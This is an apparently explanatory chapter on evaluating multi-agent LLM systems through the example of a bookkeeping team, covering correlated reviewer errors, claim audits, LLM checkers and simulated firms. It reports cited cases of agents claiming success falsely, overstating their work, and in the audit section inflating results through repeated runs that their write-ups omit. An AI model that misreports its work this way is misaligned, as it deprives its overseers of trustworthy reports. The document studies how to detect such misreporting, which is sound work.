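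The procedure grew out of earlier attempts to classify failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), after six experts had examined seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks. MAST lists 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. It gave researchers a common vocabulary, which trained people applied consistently. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

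But a MAST label describes a symptom, which can have many causes. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification". The underlying error was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handover in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. In all 44, a verifier approved something false, but to catch the error it would have had to check a source in one case and the original request in another. Telling the review agent to verify more carefully would not tell it which to check.

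### Comparing failures with successes

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents answer questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields by discussing them over several rounds. They then compared 3,211 failed discussions with 500 that reached the right answer, a comparison that a study of failures alone lacks. They used an annotator that did not know which of these discussions had failed.

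| Problem in the discussion | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
| Wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Of the successful discussions, 91.2% contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed discussions, but they differed greatly in whether the agents recovered. Some of that difference follows almost by definition, since agents that keep a wrong framing to the end will rarely give the right answer. The equal rates of faulty reasoning are more informative, because they imply that an evaluator who only counts mistakes could not tell successful discussions from failed ones.

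Pitre and colleagues also report how the majority's answer changed between the first round and the last. Their figures imply that groups starting with a wrong majority ended up right 34% of the time, while groups starting with a right majority ended up wrong 9% of the time. These are the correction and false-correction rates for discussion, which helped on average. On ethical questions it did harm, correcting 11% of wrong majorities and turning 17% of right ones wrong. When only a minority began with the right answer, that minority was more than twice as likely to be overruled as to change the outcome.

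Enlarging the groups from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. On questions that needed several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The agents ran on open-weight models, many of them small, so stronger models may recover more often. Still, the bookkeeping firm should probably give its agents access to the lease before adding two more reviewers.

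### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose two reviewers check every invoice separately and each misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same errors, that probability is higher, and a correlation coefficient measures by how much.

Let *X* be 1 if reviewer A misses an error and 0 if A catches it, and define *Y* in the same way for reviewer B. Call their miss rates *m*_A and *m*_B. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is the chance that both miss minus the chance expected under independence, *P*(both miss) − *m*_A*m*_B. The standard deviation of *X* is √(*m*_A(1 − *m*_A)), and that of *Y* has the same form. The correlation φ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which rearranges to

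*P*(both miss) = *m*_A*m*_B + φ√(*m*_A(1 − *m*_A)*m*_B(1 − *m*_B))

When both miss rates are 0.2, the square root equals 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 12% of the errors get past both reviewers. Out of 200 errors, that is 24, instead of the 8 expected if the reviewers' misses were independent. The firm added reviewer B to catch the errors that A misses, but B catches only 40% of those, compared with 80% of all errors.

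To estimate φ, the evaluator gives both reviewers the same test errors, keeps each from seeing the other's verdict, and counts how many errors both catch, only the first catches, only the second catches, and neither catches. The earlier test of the bookkeeping team did not give all four counts, because the review agent never saw the 60 errors that the intake agent rejected. Suppose the evaluator now gives the review agent those 60 errors too, uncorrected, and it catches 45.

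| | Review agent misses | Review agent catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent misses | 91 | 49 | 140 |
| Intake agent catches | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 106 | 94 | 200 |

The correlation is

φ = (91 × 45 − 49 × 15) / √(140 × 60 × 106 × 94) = 0.37

If the two agents had missed errors independently, about 74 errors would have passed both (140 × 106 / 200). Another 17 got through because the agents tended to miss the same errors. The review agent caught 75% of the errors that the intake agent had also caught, but only 35% of the errors that the intake agent had missed.

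Two reviewers' misses can be correlated just because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose neither reviewer misses any of the easier half of the errors, and each independently misses 40% of the harder half. Each then misses 20% overall, but both miss the same 8%, which gives a correlation of 0.25. The evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of error. If the correlation disappears within types, the reviewers both struggle with particular types, such as errors in rent periods, and the owner can assign a specific check to those. If it remains, the reviewers are probably misreading the documents in the same way.

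### How correlated real models are

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran this kind of test on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the texts, found 56 errors in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the errors and both missed 65. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss about 54. These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the errors the two models missed.

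Using GPT-5.4 as the second reviewer helped, because a second review by Claude would have left 86 errors unfound. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. They found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The benefit may therefore have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. The study is small, and the number of errors Claude found varied from 29 to 56 between runs. The study also used automatic matching to determine whether a comment had identified an error, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

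More reviewers bring less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For *k* = 9 judges, the result is about 2.2, and it can't rise above 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges are added. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" on ambiguous sentences may be defensible readings. But the correlation was just as high, at 0.44, on a task with fixed correct answers. The estimates settled after about 200 items, which is a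 practical size for a firm's own test.

Choosing models from different companies is less of a safeguard than it seems. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The overlap was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models in that study scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right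 on 98.4% of the questions.

A low correlation with other reviewers does not show that a reviewer is good, because one that approved invoices at random would have a correlation of zero with every other reviewer. The evaluator also has to look at miss rates and false alarms, and even recent models do poorly on these in code review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to judge finished code, half of it correct and half wrong. Seven of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. On average, the models judged 53% of the items correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

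That test was harder than reviewing typical work, because all the wrong code came from agents that had already submitted it as finished. A reviewer in an organization also sees only the errors that earlier agents missed.

### Copies that make the same choices

Agents that run on the same model can make the same choices even when their options are almost unlimited. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early trial in which agents built a game and 18 of 30 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another trial, more than half of a group of agents chose one of two kinds of software project and ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

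Agents' matching decisions, unlike their matching names, can do harm by multiplying a small mistake. In one run, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The bookkeeping team could do something similar if a bank connection failed and every agent resent its query at once. The observed examples come from Claude models in nearly identical situations, and Anthropic expects agents with different histories to vary more. The firm's agents have different roles, but they share one set of notes and possibly one model, so the evaluator should measure how much their decisions overlap instead of assuming that different roles prevent it.

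This similarity makes agreement between agents weaker evidence that they are right. If two human bookkeepers separately arrive at a tax bill of $4,317.22, they are probably right, because two people seldom make the same mistake. But if two copies of an agent both apply the same false exemption, they will arrive at the same wrong figure.

### Believing a liar and ignoring a witness

Agents also have to decide which colleagues to believe. Anthropic tested this in two ways. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models'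 accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

The second experiment used a "hidden profile", a design from social psychology. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains how to build one for language models. All the agents receive some common facts that favor the wrong option, and each also receives facts that no other agent has. Together, the private facts show that another option is better. The group is compared with a single agent that receives all the facts, whose score serves as the ceiling. If that agent chooses correctly and the group doesn't, this suggests that the discussion caused the failure rather than the difficulty of the question.

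Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. Four agents voting at random would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, so most of the other models did no better than chance. The agents either did not mention their private facts or gave way once a consensus had formed.

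An evaluator can build the same test for bookkeeping. Every agent sees an invoice, purchase order and delivery note that match. Only the intake agent has an email in which the supplier says that this invoice replaces an earlier one, and only the reconciliation agent has the bank record of the earlier payment. The team should refuse to pay, but it will refuse only if both agents share this information and the others take it into account.

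The owner might respond to the lying scout by telling agents to ignore any report that no colleague confirms. That would protect them from a single unreliable source, but they would also ignore the email and the bank record, because in a hidden profile only one agent knows each decisive fact. If the owner told them to accept every specific report from a colleague, they would use the private facts but also believe the liar. A general instruction to be more or less suspicious would therefore improve one result but worsen the other.

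Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can improve on both, presumably by judging the content of a report and not just how many colleagues support it. The firm can encourage this by requiring agents to attach a supporting document to every claim that would change an entry. An honest agent that alone knows a fact can attach the email or bank record, while a mistaken agent usually has nothing that supports its claim. The evaluator should run both kinds of test on the same version of the team and report both results, because an adjustment that improves one result may make the other much worse.

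### What agreement is worth

The value of agreement depends on how often the agents would also agree if they were wrong. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was good evidence that an answer was correct, but far weaker evidence than if the judges had been independent, because nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

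Suppose 1,000 entries contain 20 errors. One reviewer that misses 20% of errors leaves 4. A second reviewer with the same miss rate leaves 0.8 on average if the two miss errors independently, and 2.4 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The correlated reviewer still removes some errors, and whether it is worth adding depends on how many correct entries it spoils. But if every copy of the reviewer lacks the rule for prepaid rent, their agreement on prepaid rent entries is not evidence that those entries are correct.

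Agreement is stronger evidence when each agent commits to an answer before seeing the others'. Pitre and colleagues found that problems with consensus increased in the second round, when the agents first read one another's responses. The harness can collect each agent's verdict before allowing discussion. It can also send the owner the entries on which the verdicts differ, since disagreement is useful even when agreement is weak evidence.

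Agreement also means more when the agents reach it from different evidence. If the coding agent reads $4,000 on an invoice and the reconciliation agent finds a $4,000 payment in the bank's own records, both can be wrong only if the coding agent misread the invoice and the bank made an unrelated mistake that matched. If the reconciliation agent only reads the coding agent's note, it will repeat any misreading. Cuadron and Gupta's study shows how much an outside check can add. When agents built software through a series of requests without feedback, they repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests at the next request. A single message that verification had failed, without saying what was wrong, raised this to between 28% and 60%. The message was based on tests that the agents could not see or change.

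The evaluator can find out which kind of agreement the bookkeeping team produces by planting the same errors in two runs and withholding the bank statements from the reconciliation agent in the second. If the agent approves as many wrong entries with the statements as without them, it is basing its approval on what the other agents wrote.

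## Checking a random sample of claims against the facts

An evaluator who relies on the team's own reports has no independent check on them, like a reconciliation agent that only reads its colleagues' notes. A claim audit compares a random sample of the team's statements with ground truth, meaning facts established independently of what the agents said or recorded. It measures how often the team's own statements are false, unlike a seeded test, which shows how the team handles mistakes that someone else chose.

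### How often agents misreport their work

Agents often report that they have finished a task when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success" and measures it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use personal apps and software checks the resulting database. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures were false successes.

The owner of a firm needs to know how many "done" messages are true. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, measured this for two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent reported completion 331 times and was wrong 64 times, so 80.7% of its claims were true. The weaker agent was wrong in 118 of its 214 claims, so 44.9% were true. However, the weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. An owner therefore can't assume that all agents'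 "done" messages have the same error rate, or that an agent that reports no failures has had none.

Many false reports are partly true. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated how far the agent had succeeded. One agent had to give every table in a database the same indexes, whether the table was new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes if a key already covered several columns. An auditor who checked only that the tests had passed would have marked the report true.

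In an organization, false reports also mislead other agents. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) took ten fixes that agents in a working multi-agent system had marked "PASS" and checked whether the new code existed and whether the program used it. Of the claims about code, 40% failed. Ten claims are too few to establish a rate (if four of ten fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%). But the danger is plausible, because an agent told that a safeguard is active may skip its own precautions. The false claim may also reach the owner. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

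Complaints are a poor measure of how often agents misrepresent their work, because they include only the cases that users discovered. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of failed delegation, and 679 of them (10.3%) described an agent that misrepresented what it had done. A random sample of claims also covers the cases nobody noticed.

### Listing and drawing the claims

A claim is a statement that some fact could show to be false. "The May books are closed" is a claim, but "I will look into the rent" is not. The claim about the May books contains several smaller ones, including that every May invoice is in the ledger and that the ledger agrees with the bank, and the auditor should check these separately. Short messages such as "done", "sent" and "verified" also count, because other agents act on them. A ledger entry counts too, because it amounts to a claim that the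 firm owes a supplier a certain amount.

The auditor needs a list of all the claims the team made in a given period, which should come from the harness's log, not from the manager agent's report. A language model can extract the claims from thousands of messages. A person should then read a few dozen messages in full to see what the model missed, since a claim that isn't on the list can't be sampled.

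The auditor should copy the log to storage that the agents can't change, and draw the sample only after the period has ended. Agents that knew which claims the auditor would check could take more care over those. For the same reason, the auditor should not send questions to suppliers through the team's mailbox. A random number generator should choose the claims, because people tend to pick the ones that look odd or are easy to check.

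Some claims matter more than others, so the auditor can group them by importance and check a larger share of the important ones. Suppose the bookkeeping team makes 10,000 claims in a month.

| Group | Claims | Checked | False | Estimated false in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine entries and messages | 9,000 | 150 | 3 | 180 |
| "Done", "sent" or "verified" | 900 | 100 | 8 | 72 |
| Payments, taxes and figures for the bank | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

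The estimated total is 253 false claims, or 2.5%. Dividing the 12 false claims by the 350 checked gives 3.4%, which is too high because the auditor checked a much larger share of the "done" messages, and those were false more often. The false claim in the last group may be the most important finding, whatever the overall rate.

### Checking at a source the agents cannot change

If an agent misreads an invoice and enters the wrong amount in the ledger, checking the agent's claim against the ledger won't reveal the mistake. The auditor therefore has to check each claim against a source that the agents can't write to.

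| Claim | What the agents can write to | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| "Invoice 4471 is for $4,000" | The ledger | The supplier's file, in a read-only copy of the mailbox |
| "We paid it on May 12" | The ledger | A statement that the owner downloads from the bank |
| "The supplier agreed to a $900 credit" | The team's notes | The supplier, at the phone number in the signed contract |
| "I verified the rent against the lease" | The agent's message | The harness's log of opened files, and the lease itself |
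| "The reconciliation script passed" | The saved output | A new run on a clean copy of the data |

An agent that reports a rent as "verified" is claiming both that it checked the rent and that the rent is correct. The rent may be correct even if the agent never opened the lease. The auditor should still mark the claim that the agent checked it as false, because the owner may be counting on that check next month, when the rent could be wrong.

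The auditor should judge a claim by whether it was true when the agent made it, and record separately whether the team corrected it later. Otherwise, if an agent said on Monday that it had sent a message but didn't send it until Friday, the claim would pass the audit, even though another agent may have acted on it in between.

Independent checks may reduce false reports as well as reveal them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compares different parts of a customer-service benchmark. The rate of false success was 3% where an independent process could verify the agents' actions and 44% to 52% where the agent alone controlled the system. Those parts also involve different work, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

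### Finding what the agents left out

A sample of claims can't reveal an invoice that the team never recorded, because no claim about it exists. Financial auditors therefore trace ledger entries back to documents to find entries that shouldn't be there, and trace documents forward to the ledger to find entries that are missing. For the bookkeeping team, the auditor can pick random lines from the bank statement, the delivery records and the suppliers' statements of account, and look for each one in the books. The bank statement alone is not enough, because an unpaid invoice doesn't appear on it.

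Reports can also mislead by omission, as Owen and Bye describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for training language models. It compared the results with a method from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real gain. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

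Epoch's own researchers checked the two write-ups and concluded that the descriptions of the methods were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. An auditor who sampled sentences from such a write-up might mark nearly all of them as true. Finding the repeated runs required looking at the record of what the agents did.

An auditor can do this systematically by first listing what an honest report must disclose. For the bookkeeping team, the list might include entries an agent changed to make the ledger match the bank, checks that failed before one succeeded, and questions suppliers haven't answered. The auditor counts these in the harness's log and then reads the manager's report to see whether it includes them. Two write-ups are too few to show how common such omissions are, but both left out the same kind of information, so the extra work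 seems worthwhile.

### How many claims to check

Suppose a share *e* of the team's claims is false and the auditor checks *n* independent claims. The chance that all of them are true is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of clean checks needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a limit of *e*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*)

For a limit of 1%, the auditor has to check 299 independent claims and find no errors. If *n* claims contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The firm's limit of 5 wrong invoices in 1,000 requires 598 claims with no errors. The limit of 1 serious failure in 10,000 would require about 30,000, which is too many for an ordinary claim audit.

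A good team can easily fail this test. If 0.5% of the team's claims are false, half the limit of 1%, a sample of 299 claims has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. The auditor can allow for one error by checking 473 claims, but has to choose that plan before starting. An auditor who checks 299, finds an error and only then extends the sample gives a bad team a second chance to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

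At five minutes a claim, 299 checks take about 25 hours. Software can reduce this by comparing payments with the bank's records, so that people only have to read leases and call suppliers. The firm can also spread the checks over three months, as long as it doesn't change the models, instructions or tools during that time, because it would then be checking a different team.

### When false claims come in groups

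The calculation assumes that claims are true or false independently of each other. But agents share beliefs, such as the false sales-tax exemption in the team's notes, so false claims tend to cluster. Claims based on the same note tend to be all true or all false, so checking ten of them is little better than checking one.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly claims in the same cluster tend to be true or false together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always all true or all false. Suppose 2% of all claims are false and ρ is 0.3. If the auditor finds a false claim, the chance that another claim from the same cluster is also false is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 31%.

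If the sample contains *m* claims from each cluster, its effective size is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

This is the same formula by which nine model judges were worth about two independent votes. With ten claims per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 3.7, so 299 claims are worth about 81 independent ones. If the auditor finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/81, or about 3.7%, instead of 1%. To get the bound back to 1%, the auditor would need to check about 1,100 claims and find no errors.

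Taking only one claim from each cluster requires far fewer checks, because *m* is then 1 and the correlation drops out. If the firm has 400 suppliers and most shared beliefs each concern a single supplier, the auditor can choose 299 suppliers and check one claim about each. Suppliers with more claims should have a proportionally higher chance of selection, or the result will describe the average supplier instead of the average claim. Sampling this way doesn't help with a mistake that affects every supplier, such as a missing rule for prepaid rent.

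The auditor can't estimate ρ from an audit that finds no errors, because there are no false claims to compare. The auditor has to use errors from earlier months or seeded tests instead, and should try several ways of forming clusters, such as by supplier, by agent and by the note that the agents relied on. When the auditor finds a false claim, they should search the team's records for every other entry that depends on the same belief. One sampled error about sales tax could lead the auditor to fifty others that the firm can correct.

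### Using a language model as the checker

People can check a few hundred claims a month, but a language model could check all 10,000. It will make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of the team's claims. The Rogan–Gladen formula, originally a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, corrects for both kinds of mistake:

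share false = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the result is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Out of 1,000 claims, 40 are false. The checker flags 32 of them and 48 true claims, 80 in total. Most of the flags are false alarms because true claims are much more common.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration sample that both a person and the model have checked. If the specificity is really 0.92, the same 8% flag rate implies that no claims are false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration sample. They also ask whether the model is worth using, because the people who check the calibration sample could estimate the error rate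 directly. None of the seven model judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human checks alone on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though one was on an easier benchmark.

The model is less likely to help when error rates are low. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides formulas for comparing the options. One option is prediction-powered inference, which takes the share of claims the model flags outside the hand-checked sample and subtracts the model's average error within that sample. A tuned version starts from the hand-checked result and adjusts it only partly toward the model's. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example, with 200 claims that a person and the model both check and 1,000 more that only the model checks.

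| Method | Margin around the 4% estimate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 human checks alone | ±2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 points |

Two of the three methods that use the model give less precise estimates than ignoring it would. The tuned method improves precision about as much as 65 more human checks would. A better checker, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, would change the result, reducing even the Rogan–Gladen margin to about 2.3 points.

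The weaker checker is still useful for finding errors to fix. If a person reviews the 80 claims it flags out of 1,000, they will find 32 of the 40 false ones. A random 80 would contain about 3 false claims. The firm can use the checker to find errors and the random sample to measure how many there are.

Prediction-powered inference, the most precise method, can mislead when the calibration batch has a different share of false claims from the real work. Suppose the auditor calibrates the checker on a seeded batch in which 20% of the claims are false, and its missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel out, so it flags exactly 20%. If it then flags 8% of claims in a real month when only 4% are false, prediction-powered inference would make no correction and report 8%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the share of false claims changes, as long as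 the checker treats true and false claims as it did before. That condition may fail if planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. If the checker catches only half of the natural errors, the same 8% flag rate would mean that 6.7% of claims are false, not the 4% the formula gives.

The condition can also fail when the auditor compares two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two model judges to compare two small models on biology questions. The better model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when both models shared a single calibration, the Rogan–Gladen correction put the better model 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, because the judges were much worse at spotting its wrong answers. An auditor who compares the bookkeeping team with a single agent should therefore calibrate the checker separately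 on each one's claims. Fiedler also recommends reporting the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the two judges on the better model, it was 0.09 and 0.18, too low for any correction to be trusted. For the checker in the bookkeeping example, it is 0.75.

The checker should see the claim and the independent source, but not the agents' explanation of why the claim is true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that model judges treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. A checker that runs on the same model as the agents may also make the same errors.

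### An audit of research reports

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report an audit of an agent organization's claims. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, runs about 200 data-analysis and literature-search agents on a research question for up to 12 hours. The agents share a structured record of their findings, and the system writes reports that cite a source for every statement. The developers extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge them. The experts could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to repeat an analysis or search the literature themselves. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

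| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Repeating the work exposed mistakes that a reader of the report would have missed. One claim was that two measurements in mice had a very strong negative correlation. The expert who redid the analysis found only a weak correlation that wasn't statistically significant. The original result was wrong because an agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice.

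The figure for interpretation may be too high. The experts assumed, as instructed, that the rest of the report was correct and judged only whether these statements were reasonable inferences from it, so a reasonable inference from a false result would have passed. For example, "profit fell because rent rose" could count as supported even if the bookkeeping team had recorded a year's rent in one month. The firm's audit should put statements that explain the figures in a separate group, and the auditor should check the underlying figures before judging the explanations.

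The sample also contains less information than 102 independent statements would. If the statements were independent, the 95% interval for overall accuracy would be about 71% to 86%. But they come from three reports that the developers chose as representative, about 34 statements from each, and Kosmos typically bases 25 claims on 8 or 9 agent runs, so one faulty run can affect several claims. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 within each report, the sample would be equivalent to about 24 independent statements, and the interval would widen to roughly 60% to 91%. An auditor with time for 102 checks would learn more by checking three statements in each of 34 reports.

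Such checks are slow. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a scientist needs about two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At those rates, checking the 83 statements on data and literature would take about 117 hours. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

### Work with no quick ground truth

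Some claims can't yet be checked against a source. The bookkeeping team may say that a customer will pay by June, or that a repair counts as an expense, though the tax office might dispute that two years later. The auditor can record each claim with the date when the outcome should be known, and meanwhile check the parts that can already be checked, such as what the repair invoice says.

An expert who has already worked out the answer can also check the claims. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each run had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions. They graded both of the agents' write-ups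 and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The evidence is limited to those two graded papers and three other runs, two of them pilots. The judges knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Each review took days of an expert's time. A bookkeeping firm can copy the design with less of an expert's time by collecting 50 difficult decisions that its accountant has already made and asking the team to decide the same cases without seeing the accountant's answers. To remove the main source of bias, a second accountant can grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from the team.

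The study also shows a limit of claim audits. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped attractive conclusions that their tests contradicted, and one script could reproduce every result in the paper. But one agent concluded that a model's internal signals would not work after trying only a few ways of using them. Its individual results could pass a claim audit even though the conclusion did not follow from them. The auditor therefore has to list the main conclusion as a separate claim. Even if every claim in a paper is true, the paper may still be of little use.

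The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms often matched those of the human experts. A subagent that reviewed the drafts never recommended acceptance. Neither paper deserved acceptance, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the subagent recognized bad work or rejected everything. They had evidence of its sensitivity but not of its specificity, and correcting its verdicts would require both. A firm that calibrates a checker therefore needs good work in the sample as well as bad.

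Human experts make mistakes too. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. So two people should independently judge some of the same claims. If they disagree about 10% of the team's tax decisions, the firm can't use their verdicts to show an error rate below 1%.

Claims that nobody can settle yet should stay in the results as a separate group. Suppose an auditor samples 300 claims and finds 280 true, 5 false and 15 that will remain open until the tax office responds. The share of false claims in the sample is then between 1.7% and 6.7%. Leaving out the open claims would give 1.8%, but that is a fair estimate only if the open claims, which involve the hardest decisions, are no more likely to be false than the others.

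## Running a simulated company for a long time

Some of an agent organization's worst mistakes, such as a forgotten credit or a tax rule the team misunderstood in January, take months to do damage. A firm that waited for them to appear in its real books would need most of a year to get one result and would bear every loss. In a simulated company, the evaluator can run the same months in hours or days and repeat them as often as the budget allows. Ground truth is also much easier to get than in a claim audit, because the simulator generates the facts.

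### Building the simulated firm

The simulator needs a true ledger that the agents can neither read nor change. When a simulated supplier delivers $4,000 worth of paper, the simulator records the delivery and the debt in that ledger. It then gives the agents documents, which may be late, incomplete or wrong, such as an invoice for $4,400. The evaluator can compare the team's books with the true ledger at any time without calling a supplier or reading a lease.

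Most social simulations built on language models are a poor starting point for a simulated company. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) notes that they can hold up to 100,000 agents but focus on attitudes and behavior, so the world around the agents is more of a setting than a closed economy. A bookkeeping trial needs a closed economy because every dollar that leaves one account has to arrive in another.

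In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town and checked at every simulated hour that the recorded total of money matched the sum of the agents' balances. They also checked that the change in each agent's balance equaled the sum of its transactions, and they used a second program to recalculate the results from the raw records. A bookkeeping simulator needs similar checks, because a mistake in the true ledger would look like a mistake by the agents.

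Mistakes should also have delayed consequences. If the team pays a supplier late twice, the supplier might demand cash in advance two months later. If the team agrees on a credit with a supplier in March, the May invoice should omit it, so that an agent has to remember the credit.

Some suppliers and customers should try to deceive the team. For example, one might send the same invoice under a new number, another might deny having agreed to a credit, and a fraudster might ask the team to change a supplier's bank details. Fixed scripts make runs easy to compare, but a scripted supplier can't answer an unexpected question. A language model can, but its replies vary between runs. A reasonable compromise is to fix the facts and the lies in advance and let a model write the emails.

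The evaluator then adds shocks on random dates, so that the agents can't prepare for them. A shock might be a bank feed that fails for four days or a month with twice as many invoices. Just before each shock, the evaluator saves the simulation's whole state, including the agents' notes and messages, and runs two copies from that point, one with the shock and one without. The evaluator also seeds errors at about the natural rate, which is 2% for the bookkeeping team, so that the reviewers don't become unusually suspicious.

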